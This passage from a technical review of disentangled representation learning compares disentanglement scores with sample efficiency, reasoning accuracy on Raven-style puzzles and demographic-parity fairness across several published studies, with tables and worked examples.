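Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, repeated the efficiency test with a different family of encoders. Their variational autoencoder replaces the usual normal distribution for each code with a distribution over 64 categories, spaced equally along a line. This is meant to prevent rotations of the codes, which the penalty in an ordinary variational autoencoder does not rule out when two codes have equal variance. A grid of categories maps onto itself only when rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and these rotations only swap or reverse the codes. The nearest grid points also differ in just one code, while points that differ in more than one are at least $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart, so placing similar images close together favours changing one code at a time.

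The discrete encoder scored higher than its ordinary counterpart in 31 of 36 combinations of disentanglement score and data set, and its median MIG on MPI3D was about double. Friede and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each score and the efficiency ratio, using the same two readouts. With logistic regression, only MIG correlated positively with efficiency on all six data sets. The results for DCI, Modularity and SAP depended on the data set, and high BetaVAE or FactorVAE scores sometimes came with lower efficiency.

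With boosted trees, the correlations were as follows. SmallNORB is a set of grey-scale photographs of toys.

| Score | dSprites | Coloured dSprites | SmallNORB | Cars3D | 3DShapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.03 | 0.12 | -0.19 | 0.09 | 0.20 | -0.50 |
| FactorVAE | -0.02 | 0.08 | -0.27 | 0.07 | 0.19 | -0.44 |
| MIG | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.19 | -0.14 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
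| Modularity | -0.29 | -0.03 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.08 | -0.49 |
| SAP | -0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | -0.07 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

MIG's correlation is no longer positive on every data set, as it is slightly negative on Cars3D. The correlation for DCI's D score is positive on all six, though almost zero on MPI3D. Both scores have their highest or second-highest correlation on 3DShapes, where Locatello and colleagues found their exception with the same two scores and the same readout.

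The most striking correlations are on MPI3D. MIG and SAP, which track compactness, correlate with efficiency at 0.61 and 0.45, while BetaVAE, FactorVAE and Modularity, which mostly track modularity, correlate at between -0.44 and -0.50. This may be because a tree trained on only 100 examples does better when a single code carries the whole factor, since it then has to find only one useful variable to split on. Encoders with high BetaVAE scores might also hold more information. Their readouts would then improve more between 100 and 10,000 labels, which would lower the efficiency ratio even if they were more accurate at both sizes. A correlation with the ratio alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

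Some of the small correlations are also weak evidence because the scores barely varied. On Cars3D, at least three quarters of the plain discrete encoders had a BetaVAE score of 100.0%, so the score cannot rank most of them against each other.

### Labelled encoders for causally related factors

The encoders discussed so far learned without labels, mostly from images whose factors vary independently. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied encoders that receive labels for factors, some of which cause others. In their synthetic Pendulum images, the angles of a pendulum and a light determine the length and position of a shadow. A prior that treats the codes as independent conflicts with such labels, and Shen and colleagues prove that methods with this prior fail to disentangle causally related factors even when trained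 with labels.

The paper's own method, DEAR, uses a structural causal model as the prior, which is a set of equations that compute each factor from its causes and random noise. DEAR learns these equations together with the encoder and an image generator, but it needs factor labels for some images and at least the causal order of the factors.

The later tasks combine several factors. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels such as "young" and "smiling". Its task is to predict whether a portrait meets six conditions at once, including being young and wearing make-up. The Pendulum task is to predict whether the shadow has been replaced by a random one. A small neural network makes each prediction from the codes. The table gives some of the CelebA results in percent. ResNet50 is a standard image-recognition network, and GraphVAE is an autoencoder with a causal structure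 among its codes.

| Model | Accuracy, 100 labels | Accuracy, 10,000 labels | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 on raw images | 68.1 | 79.5 | 85.6 |
| ResNet50 pretrained to predict the factors | 76.8 | 83.8 | 91.7 |
| GraphVAE with factor labels | 67.9 | 72.1 | 94.1 |
| beta-TCVAE with factor labels | 77.1 | 81.6 | 94.5 |
| DEAR, nonlinear version | 84.4 | 85.1 | 99.2 |
| DEAR, nonlinear, factor labels for 10% of images | 80.3 | 80.9 | 99.3 |

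Shen and colleagues warn that the efficiency ratio can mislead when a method is always inaccurate. In their own table, GraphVAE has a higher efficiency than the pretrained ResNet50, although it is about 9 points less accurate with 100 labels and almost 12 points less accurate with 10,000. The version of DEAR with a tenth of the factor labels has the highest efficiency, but it is about 4 points less accurate than the full version at both sample sizes.

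Full DEAR has the highest accuracy at both training-set sizes, so its advantage does not depend on the ratio. Pendulum comes closer to a matched comparison. With the full training set, nonlinear DEAR reached 92.6% and GraphVAE 91.9%. With 100 labels, they reached 90.6% and 86.1%. The gap grew from 0.7 to 4.5 points, which is good evidence that DEAR's codes are easier to learn from. However, DEAR saves labels only on the new task. On CelebA, full DEAR had already used factor labels for all 162,770 training images.

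To test whether disentanglement was the reason, Shen and colleagues adapted the FactorVAE score to causally related factors. The evaluator fixes one factor and draws the others from the true causal model rather than independently. A round counts as correct only if the lowest-variance code is the one that was assigned to the fixed factor in training. Across seven supervised encoders, higher scores correlated with better performance, and accuracy with 100 labels was among the outcomes that rose most steeply.

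With only seven encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Four of the seven were versions of DEAR that differed only in how heavily training weighted the factor labels, and the other three were variational autoencoders. DEAR trains its encoder and generator adversarially, against a network trained to tell their outputs apart, so a difference between DEAR and the autoencoders could come from the training method. Within DEAR, weighting the labels more heavily could improve both separation and informativeness. Shen and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' weaker results to codes that are entangled and less informative, but the comparison does not separate these two causes.

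### How easily a readout can use the codes

A more direct approach is to measure how large a readout has to be before it can use the codes. This is the explicitness score of Eastwood and colleagues. For each factor, one trains readouts of increasing capacity $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_T$, for example forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plots their error on test images against capacity. Let $A$ be the area between this curve and a horizontal line at the lowest error the code ever reaches, measured up to the capacity where it reaches it. Then

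$$E = 1-\frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^b-\ell^*)},$$

where $\ell^b$ is the error of a baseline that ignores the codes and $\ell^*$ is the lowest possible error. The denominator is the area of the triangle one gets if error falls in a straight line from $\ell^b$ to $\ell^*$. The score for the whole representation is the average over factors.

Three invented codes illustrate how it behaves. The example uses readouts of capacity 0, 1 and 2, a baseline error of 1 and a lowest possible error of 0.

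| Code | Error at capacity 0 | Error at capacity 1 | Error at capacity 2 | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Complete but tangled | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Noisy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The noisy code gets a perfect explicitness score because a larger readout does not improve its accuracy, even though the first code is at least as accurate at every readout capacity. Explicitness therefore has to be interpreted together with informativeness, much like the efficiency ratio and accuracy.

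Explicitness also depends on the type of readout and the number of codes. Linear mixtures of the MPI3D factors scored 1.0 with neural networks, the smallest of which is a linear model, but 0.72 with forests. With neural networks, an autoencoder with 10 codes scored 0.72 and one with 500 codes scored 0.93, partly because a linear readout of a longer vector has more weights to fit.

The main test used 30 encoders for MPI3D: plain autoencoders, variational autoencoders and beta-VAEs, each with 10 or 50 codes and five random seeds. Eastwood and colleagues averaged each encoder's performance over the 14 single-factor and weighted-sum tasks described earlier, using small readouts that were either linear models or forests with trees at most ten levels deep. The table gives each score's ordinary (Pearson) correlation with that average, then its rank correlation.

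| Score | Linear readouts | Linear readouts, by rank | Forests | Forests, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement (D) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Completeness (C) | near 0 | -0.07 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Informativeness (I) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Explicitness (E) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Eastwood and colleagues report a correlation of 0.28 for completeness with linear readouts, but this looks like a misprint. The p-value beside it is 0.9, whereas a correlation of 0.28 across 30 encoders would have a p-value of about 0.13. The separate correlations for the two kinds of task are also much lower, at 0.04 and 0.00.

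The correlations for the older scores depend heavily on the readout. Disentanglement and completeness predict almost nothing about performance with linear readouts, but with forests, disentanglement predicts performance nearly as well as explicitness does, and slightly better by rank correlation. We would expect this pattern from the rotation example.

Informativeness cannot account for the result with forests. The formula for partial correlation also needs the correlation between disentanglement and informativeness, which the table does not contain, but one can ask how low the partial correlation could go for any value of it. With 0.80 for disentanglement and 0.40 for informativeness, the minimum is

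$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80^2-0.40^2}{1-0.40^2}}\approx 0.76.$$

At least among these encoders, separated codes were associated with better-performing forests even when informativeness was equal. Other differences between the three kinds of autoencoder could also explain this. The number of codes varied too, and part of the 0.96 for explicitness may arise because longer vectors are both more explicit and easier for a linear model to use.

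The readouts behind these correlations had ample training data, about 295,000 labelled images from MPI3D. Eastwood and colleagues also trained neural-network readouts on 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images. With more images, the gap in error between learned codes and synthetic codes built from the true factors shrank, as did the gap between short and long vectors. The choice of representation therefore mattered most when labels were scarce. However, the synthetic codes included linear mixtures of the factors as well as separated factors, so this result does not show that disentanglement was the cause.

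## Abstract visual reasoning

Abstract visual reasoning is a harder test than predicting single factors, because the model has to compare several factors across several images and work out which follow a rule. Van Steenkiste and colleagues found in 2019 that encoders with higher disentanglement scores learned such a task from fewer examples. Nai and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with a wider range of encoders and concluded that the task does not require disentanglement.

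### The puzzle

The task imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of human reasoning. Each puzzle has eight images in a three-by-three grid, an empty cell at the bottom right, and six candidate images to fill it. One, two or three factors stay constant within each row. They are the same factors in every row, but their values can differ between rows. In one 3DShapes puzzle, the constant factors are wall colour, object shape and viewing angle. Both images in the third row show a cylinder between blue walls from the same angle, so the missing image must show the same. Its other three factors can take any value.

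The solver cannot tell from the third row alone which factors the rule constrains. If an unconstrained factor has four possible values, the two images in that row will agree on it by chance a quarter of the time. The solver has to check the first two rows to find out whether the agreement is part of the rule.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues generated each puzzle in five steps:

1. Draw whether one, two or three factors stay constant.
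2. Draw which factors these are.
3. Draw a value of each constant factor for each row.
4. Draw the other factors for all nine images, and redraw any that happen to be constant across the first two rows.
5. Make five wrong answers by taking the correct image and redrawing its unconstrained factors and one constant factor until the image breaks the rule.

A wrong answer can match the correct one in all but one of the constant factors. If an encoder loses object shape, no reasoning model can reject wrong answers that break the rule only in shape. The task rewards encoders that keep every factor, whether or not they encode the factors separately.

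For the puzzles, van Steenkiste and colleagues dropped orientation from dSprites because a square or an ellipse can look the same when rotated. They added object colour and background shade, and reduced the number of sizes, positions and viewing angles so that people could tell the values apart.

### How the relation network scores an answer

The reasoning model is a Wild Relation Network, which scores one candidate at a time. For candidate $a$, let $E$ be the set of nine code vectors from the eight given images and $a$. The score is

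$$\text{score}(a)=f\Big(\sum_{e,e'\in E} g(e,e')\Big).$$

The small neural network $g$ compares two images and returns a vector. The same $g$ handles every pair, which makes it hard for the model to memorise individual images. The model adds up the vectors over all pairs, and a second small network, $f$, turns the sum into a score. The model chooses the candidate with the highest score. Guessing gives 17% accuracy.

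Separated codes might help $g$ in this design. To detect a constant wall colour, $g$ has to determine whether two images have the same wall colour, regardless of their other attributes. If one code holds wall colour, $g$ only needs to check whether that code has the same value in both images.

### Scores and accuracy over 100,000 steps

Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders on the two image sets, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, six penalty strengths and five seeds. They then trained ten relation networks on each encoder's frozen codes, 3,600 in all. Each training step used 32 newly generated puzzles, so the number of examples a network had seen was proportional to the number of steps.

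Some relation networks received the true factor values as a baseline, and these did well after only a few training steps. Models that had to learn their own image encoder from the puzzles performed poorly on average, and some runs never exceeded chance accuracy. Models with pretrained codes did better, averaging about 80% on dSprites and 90% on 3DShapes.

The table gives the rank correlation of several measures with reasoning accuracy at three points in training.

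| Measure | dSprites, 5,000 steps | dSprites, 20,000 | dSprites, 100,000 | 3DShapes, 5,000 steps | 3DShapes, 20,000 | 3DShapes, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.37 | -0.13 |
| BetaVAE score | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| MIG | 0.27 | 0.24 | -0.08 | 0.12 | -0.08 | -0.43 |
| SAP | 0.19 | 0.17 | -0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 | -0.26 |
| Reconstruction error | -0.42 | -0.42 | -0.67 | -0.30 | -0.38 | -0.52 |

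Early in training, the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores predicted accuracy well, while MIG and SAP predicted it weakly. By 100,000 steps, reconstruction error predicted accuracy better than any of the four scores. Van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that disentangled codes are more sample-efficient, and that with enough examples a neural network can overcome the difficulty of using entangled ones. Their few-sample regime extended to 20,000 steps, or 640,000 puzzles. By that point on 3DShapes, reconstruction error was already as good a predictor as the FactorVAE score.

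The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores probably did best because they resemble the task. Both depend on how the codes behave across images that share one factor and differ in the rest, and $g$ has to detect such shared factors. Van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest this explanation and also point out that the better predictors mostly measure modularity rather than compactness.

They argued that differences in information could not explain the result, since most encoders reconstructed the images well and reconstruction error was a weaker predictor early on. But reconstruction error is a poor measure of information about the factors. It sums errors over pixels, and changing a small object's shape alters few of them. An encoder can therefore reconstruct an image almost perfectly and still lose a factor the puzzle depends on.

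Their split of the encoders by final accuracy gives somewhat better evidence, although selecting by outcome can distort the results. In the more accurate half on dSprites, where lost information should matter less, the FactorVAE score still had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy after 5,000 steps. Lower reconstruction error helped mainly in the less accurate half.

A reviewer of the paper by van Steenkiste and colleagues objected that the finding has little practical use, because anyone who has the true factors needed to compute a score can train the relation network on them directly. Van Steenkiste and colleagues replied that they wanted to test whether disentangled codes are useful at all, which many earlier papers had assumed, not to show how to find them.

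Two later studies do not need factor values. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the experiment on 3DShapes with encoders trained on pairs of images that share some factors. With few puzzles, encoders with a lower training loss, which can be computed without factor values, did clearly better at reasoning. *DAReN* (2021) trained the encoder and the reasoning model together, so the puzzles' rules guided the encoder. It reports better reasoning and higher disentanglement scores than its baselines. However, encoders with a lower loss or trained on the puzzles might also keep more information about the factors, so neither result shows that disentanglement caused the better reasoning.

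### Encoders trained without pressure to disentangle

Nai and colleagues trained 720 encoders on the same two image sets. Half were variational autoencoders with the same settings as in the 2019 study, and half used BYOL, which does not push the codes to be independent. On each encoder's codes they trained five relation networks and five Transformers, which treat the nine images as a sequence and use information from all the others when processing each one. That made 7,200 reasoning models, each trained for 10,000 steps.

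The next table compares the best encoder from each family. MED is a variant of DCI disentanglement that computes importances from mutual information, which allows comparison between representations of different lengths.

| Puzzles and reasoning model | Best autoencoder, accuracy | Best BYOL encoder, accuracy | MED, autoencoder | MED, BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, relation network | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
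| 3DShapes, Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| dSprites, relation network | 68.7% | 72.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| dSprites, Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

On 3DShapes the gaps are small compared with the variation between reasoning models trained on the same encoder. The 87.1% result has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. But BYOL matched the autoencoders on both image sets, which is enough to refute the claim that a high MED is necessary. Nai and colleagues also trained 72 encoders with SimSiam, a method similar to BYOL, and the best reached 85.1% on 3DShapes with relation networks.

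The best encoders did not differ clearly in sample efficiency either. With relation networks on 3DShapes, BYOL started ahead and finished higher, but the autoencoder caught up in between. With Transformers, BYOL learned faster, but the two finished close together. These comparisons include only the best encoder in each family, so they do not describe typical encoders.

On 3DShapes, the averages over all 180 encoders per family don't fully support the claim that BYOL codes are entangled. The last two columns give each measure's rank correlation with relation-network accuracy after 5,000 steps.

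| Measure | Mean, autoencoders | Mean, BYOL | Correlation, autoencoders | Correlation, BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 93.7% | 99.9% | 0.58 | -0.06 |
| FactorVAE score | 82.3% | 96.1% | 0.62 | -0.32 |
| MIG | 25.5% | 8.1% | 0.04 | -0.45 |
| SAP | 6.5% | 1.2% | 0.32 | -0.52 |
| MED | 45.4% | 23.7% | 0.18 | -0.51 |
| Accuracy of a linear readout | 78.0% | 96.6% | 0.91 | 0.77 |

BYOL scores low on MIG, SAP and MED, but it scores higher than the autoencoders on BetaVAE and FactorVAE, the two metrics that best predicted reasoning in 2019. Its success therefore shows that a high MIG, SAP or MED score isn't necessary, but it doesn't show whether a high BetaVAE or FactorVAE score is.

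The BYOL codes are also longer, with 32 to 256 dimensions against 10 for the autoencoders. The extra length favours a linear readout and gives the FactorVAE score more dimensions among which to find one that stays constant when a factor is fixed. Length could also explain some of the negative correlations within the BYOL family. Longer codes may spread each factor over more dimensions, which would lower MIG and SAP, and also make the factors easier to read, which would improve reasoning. Nai and colleagues do not report correlations at a fixed length, so this explanation is a guess.

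### Controlling for the linear readout

In both families, a linear readout's accuracy in predicting the factors was the best or second-best predictor of reasoning. It looked much weaker in the 2019 study, where its correlation with reasoning accuracy on 3DShapes was no higher than about 0.2 during the first 10,000 steps.

Nai and colleagues trace the difference to how the linear classifier handles factors with more than two values. The 2019 study trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each value. If a single code $c$ stores object size as -1, 0 or 1, the classifier for the middle size needs a score that peaks at $c=0$, but a linear function of $c$ can only rise or fall. A multinomial classifier instead compares one linear function per value. If these functions are $-2c-1$, $0$ and $2c-1$, each is largest at its own size, so the classifier makes no errors. The 2019 method could therefore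 rate a factor as hard to read even when one code stored it perfectly.

With the corrected measure, one can test whether the FactorVAE score predicts reasoning beyond what the linear readout already predicts. Among the autoencoders on 3DShapes at 5,000 steps, the FactorVAE score correlates with reasoning at 0.62, the linear readout correlates with reasoning at 0.91, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.65. The partial correlation is

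$$\frac{0.62-0.65\times 0.91}{\sqrt{(1-0.65^2)(1-0.91^2)}}=\frac{0.0285}{0.315}\approx 0.09.$$

With 180 encoders, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. For the other five scores Nai and colleagues computed on these encoders, the same calculation gives values between -0.10 and -0.02. Nai and colleagues matched encoders on readout accuracy instead and got 0.10 for the FactorVAE score. The close agreement is partly luck, because their method adjusts only the score, and the formula for that adjustment gives 0.04.

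Earlier in training, more of the association survives.

| Steps | FactorVAE score with reasoning | Linear readout with reasoning | Partial correlation for FactorVAE | After matching by Nai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At 1,000 steps, the matched correlations for the six scores range from 0.09 for BetaVAE to 0.28 for MIG. Nai and colleagues call this a marginal advantage at the start of training. Adjusting both the score and the outcome makes the advantage look larger. The partial correlation for MIG is about 0.40, slightly higher than its raw correlation of 0.36, because MIG barely correlates with the linear readout in these encoders.

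When informativeness is measured by the error of a linear regression instead, and after the same matching, better regression results go with worse reasoning at 1,000 steps (a correlation of -0.30). It is hard to see why information that is easier to read would hurt reasoning, so some of the early correlations may reflect quirks of this set of encoders. The early advantage is consistent across most of the scores, but it comes from one image set and one type of reasoning model.

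### Is a linear readout a neutral control?

Nai and colleagues conclude that informativeness explains the benefits that earlier studies attributed to disentanglement. One can reply that a linear readout's accuracy depends on how the codes arrange information as well as how much they hold. In the controlled tests of *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations, a linear model predicted one set of labels with an accuracy of 0.11. A five-layer network reached 0.44 from the same representation, so the linear model could not use most of the information there.

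Nai and colleagues' appendix supports this reply. They also tried a neural network as the readout but rejected it because its accuracy was too similar across encoders to tell them apart. If a flexible readout recovers the factors about equally well from most of the autoencoders, those encoders hold similar amounts of information and differ mainly in how easy it is to use. Nai and colleagues count ease of use as part of informativeness, so by their definition the finding is that how the information is arranged matters a great deal. This is close to what van Steenkiste and colleagues argued, and it fits Eastwood and colleagues' result that explicitness predicts later performance better than disentanglement does.

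Controlling for ease of use can also hide a real effect. Suppose separating the factors makes them easier to read linearly, which makes the puzzles easier, and separation and reasoning have no other connection. In the simplest linear model, the correlation between the disentanglement score and reasoning would then be $0.65\times0.91\approx0.59$, and the partial correlation would be zero. The observed values, 0.62 and 0.09, are close to this. But we would expect the same values if separation had no effect and some third property, such as a well-chosen penalty strength, improved both separation and readability.

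The control is a better test of a narrower claim, that each factor needs its own code. Rotating a representation doesn't change how accurately a linear readout can recover the factors, so two encoders can match on readout accuracy even if one has separate codes and the other has mixtures. If separate codes were important for reasoning, disentanglement scores should still predict reasoning accuracy among matched encoders, but after 5,000 steps they hardly do. At that stage, linearly readable factors seem to be enough, whichever directions they lie along.

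The structure of the relation network makes this plausible. The first layer of $g$ multiplies the codes by a weight matrix, so it can undo a rotation just as a linear readout can. With random starting weights that have no preferred direction, plain gradient descent learns equally fast on average from separated and rotated codes. But both studies used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so learns differently from the two kinds of code. This might account for part of the early advantage, though neither study tested it.

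A more direct test would be to train relation networks on linear and nonlinear mixtures of the true factors. If the networks learned as easily from the linear mixtures as from the true factors, but less easily from the nonlinear mixtures, readability would be the property that matters.

The answer could also change with the reasoning model. *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Bertrand) reports evidence that disentangled representations improve generalization when the later models are sparse, meaning each relies on only a few codes, but nothing in a standard relation network favours using few codes.

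## Fairness when the sensitive factor is unknown

A readout can rely on a factor that should not affect its predictions, such as a person's sex. If that factor has its own code, the readout can ignore that code. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes make predictions fairer even when nobody knows in advance which factor is sensitive.

### Demographic parity and other criteria

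Their criterion is demographic parity, which requires the predictions $\hat y$ to have the same distribution whatever the value of the sensitive factor $s$:

$$p(\hat y = y\mid s=s_1)=p(\hat y=y\mid s=s_2)\quad\text{for all } y, s_1, s_2.$$

A bank would satisfy it by approving the same share of loan applicants in every group.

Equalized odds, a different criterion, requires predictions to have the same distribution across groups only among people with the same true outcome. Suppose half the applicants in groups A and B would repay, and a model is always right about group A but approves half of group B at random. It approves half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it rejects half of the applicants in group B who would repay and none of those in group A, which violates equalized odds. Conversely, if repayment rates differ between the groups, a model that is always right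 satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Individual fairness, a third criterion, requires similar treatment of similar people. The experiments below measure only demographic parity.

### Unfair predictions from independent factors

Locatello and colleagues assume that independent factors generate each image through an unknown process. One factor is the target $y$ and another is the sensitive factor $s$. The encoder learns from images alone, the readout also gets labels for $y$, and only the final evaluation uses $s$. Since $y$ and $s$ are independent, a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity, so any unfairness must come from prediction errors.

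They prove that even the best possible predictor can be unfair if the image omits some information about the factors. In the proof, $y$ and $s$ are each 0 or 1, and the "image" is a single number, $x=\min(y,s)$. Suppose $y$ and $s$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When $x=1$, $y$ must be 1, and when $x=0$, $y$ is 1 with probability one third. A predictor that outputs 1 with these probabilities does so in one third of the cases with $s=0$ and two thirds of those with $s=1$, although $y$ is 1 in half of the cases in both groups.

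No encoder can fix this. When $s=0$, $x$ is always 0, so only predictors that ignore $x$ treat both groups equally. Locatello and colleagues caution that disentanglement may not help in such cases. The theorem therefore shows that unfairness is possible, but it is not evidence that separated codes reduce it. In 3DShapes, the image shows every factor, so unfairness has to arise later, when the encoder loses information or the readout uses the code badly.

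### A target and a sensitive factor in one code

The following example shows how a readout can go wrong even if the encoder loses nothing. The task is to predict whether a shape lies to the right of the centre. Its horizontal position $y$ follows a standard normal distribution. The sensitive factor is the shape itself, with $s=1$ for squares and $s=-1$ for circles, which are equally common and independent of position. The encoder returns

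$$c_1=y+s,\qquad c_2=s.$$

The codes contain all the information, since $y=c_1-c_2$, but $c_1$ mixes the target with the sensitive factor.

A decision tree with one split is a readout with very little capacity. One of its two equally good options is to answer "right" when $c_1>1$. For squares, this means $y>0$, so the answer is always correct. For circles, it means $y>2$, which is rare. The tree is 76% accurate overall, but it places 50% of the squares and only 2% of the circles on the right. A larger tree can be both accurate and fair by splitting on shape first and then using a different threshold for each shape, but it has to use the sensitive code to do so.

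A shortage of labels has a similar effect on a linear readout. Suppose ridge regression predicts $y$ from $n$ examples with penalty $\Lambda$ on the squared weights, and the variances and covariances in the sample match the true ones. Its prediction is then proportional to

$$y+\frac{\Lambda}{n+\Lambda}\,s.$$

The readout cancels the effect of shape only if its weights on the two codes are equal in size and opposite in sign, but the penalty shrinks the weight on $c_2$ more. The table shows the result for $\Lambda=10$ when predictions above zero count as "right".

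| Labelled examples | Squares placed on the right | Circles placed on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 100 | 54% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 49.6% |

With separated or merely rotated codes, the $s$ term disappears from this calculation. How much a sensitive factor leaks into the predictions therefore depends on the kind of mixing and on the readout. In small samples, chance correlations between position and shape can distort the readout even when the codes are separated.

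### Fairness across 12,600 encoders

Locatello and colleagues reused 12,600 encoders from their earlier study, covering seven data sets, along with boosted trees trained on 10,000 labelled images. Each factor in turn served as the target and each of the others as the sensitive factor, which gives 30 pairs on 3DShapes. For each pair, they computed

$$\text{unfairness}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}TV\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\mid s)\big),$$

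where $|S|$ is the number of values of the sensitive factor and $TV$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the example above, the one-split tree answers "right" for 26% of all images, 24 points away from its rate for either shape, so its unfairness is 0.24. An encoder's unfairness is the average over all pairs.

On five of the seven data sets, the least fair encoders reached unfairness scores between 0.15 and 0.25, and encoders for the same data set differed considerably. Higher disentanglement scores correlated with lower unfairness on all seven data sets for every metric except Modularity. DCI disentanglement had the strongest correlation, followed by MIG, BetaVAE, FactorVAE and SAP.

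Some of this correlation is almost automatic. Since the target and the sensitive factor are independent, the true labels have the same distribution in every group. Wrong predictions are the only thing that can move the predicted distribution away from it, and if all values of $s$ are equally common,

$$\text{unfairness}\le 2\times\text{error rate}.$$

A readout with 95% accuracy can therefore have an unfairness of at most 0.10. On several of these data sets, the same boosted trees were more accurate on encoders with high disentanglement scores, so those scores would probably correlate with fairness there even if separation had no effect beyond accuracy.

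Locatello and colleagues therefore adjusted the disentanglement scores and unfairness for the average accuracy of the trees, using the nearest-neighbour method described earlier. The correlations became weaker but mostly remained. Modularity was again an exception. So were the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on 3DShapes, and the DCI disentanglement, MIG and SAP scores on SmallNORB.

The remaining correlation suggests that, among equally accurate encoders, errors depended less on the sensitive factor when the codes were better separated. The mixed-code example shows that equally accurate readouts can differ in fairness. The one-split tree makes all its errors on circles, but a readout with the same 76% accuracy could spread its errors evenly over both shapes and both sides and have zero unfairness. Locatello and colleagues chose boosted trees over logistic regression because the trees were more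 accurate. But boosted trees suit separated codes, so the correlation might be weaker with a linear readout.

Nai and colleagues list the fairness study among those that paid too little attention to informativeness. This is a strong objection to the unadjusted correlations, because prediction errors tightly limit unfairness. It is a weaker objection to the adjusted correlations, because they account for the accuracy of the boosted trees, which also measures informativeness. The adjustment was imperfect, though, because two encoders with the same average accuracy can lose information about different factors.

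### Choosing a fair encoder without the sensitive factor

To use this finding, one has to pick a fair encoder without observing the sensitive factor. Locatello and colleagues tried choosing by accuracy. In each trial, they drew a data set, a random seed, a target and a sensitive factor, then compared the most accurate classifier with a randomly chosen one. The most accurate classifier was fairer in 84.2% of trials. They reasoned that accuracy can stand in for fairness if disentanglement is the only common cause of both, but warned that it probably is not. However, a classifier's error rate limits how unfair it can be, which could produce much the same result without disentanglement.

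The 2019 paper concludes that disentangled codes make fairer classifiers possible regardless of accuracy, but Locatello wrote in his thesis two years later only that they "might help".

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the fairness test with encoders trained on image pairs. The reconstruction part of their label-free training loss correlated with unfairness as strongly as the disentanglement scores did. When the images in each pair differed in only one factor, choosing among these encoders by this loss led to fairer classifiers than choosing among unsupervised encoders by accuracy. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* notes that it may be impossible to intervene on a person's sex or race, so pairs that differ only in one of these factors may be hard to obtain.

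### When the target and the sensitive factor are correlated

In most real fairness problems, the target and the sensitive factor are correlated, which weakens the case for separated codes. Suppose the target is 1 for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and the groups are equally large. A predictor that is always right violates demographic parity by 40 percentage points. A predictor that gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions must be wrong at least 20% of the time.

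Encoding the factors separately does not remove this conflict. Even if the target has a perfect separate code, a readout that uses only that code reproduces the 40-point gap. Ignoring the sensitive code is enough for parity only if the target and sensitive factors are independent. Unsupervised encoders also tend to mix factors that were correlated in their training images, so separate codes may not be available.

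Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, addressed the correlated case with a variational autoencoder called FFVAE. Unlike the encoders above, it needs labels for the sensitive attributes during training, though not afterwards. It reserves one code $b_j$ for each sensitive attribute $a_j$ and puts everything else into a block of codes $z$. Training maximises

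$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z,b)+\alpha\log p(a|b)]-\gamma D_{KL}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big)-D_{KL}(q(z,b|x)\,\|\,p(z,b)).$$

The $\alpha$ term rewards each reserved code for predicting its attribute. The $\gamma$ term penalises dependence among the reserved codes and between them and $z$, but codes inside $z$ may still correlate with one another. To make later predictions fair with respect to one or more attributes, one deletes the corresponding codes.

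Deletion works only if the other codes contain no information about the attribute. In the example with squares and circles, deleting $c_2$ would leave only $y+s$. A linear readout would then classify 84% of squares and 16% of circles as being on the right, no matter how many labels it was trained on.

Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position correlate. They deleted the code for shape and used a small neural network to predict horizontal position. They then measured the gap between two groups' shares of positive predictions, which is twice the unfairness measure above if the groups are equally large. FFVAE removed almost the whole gap with very little loss of accuracy, while none of the baselines reduced it by more than about 0.05. The small loss suggests that the correlation was modest, since removing the gap under a strong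 correlation would have caused more errors.

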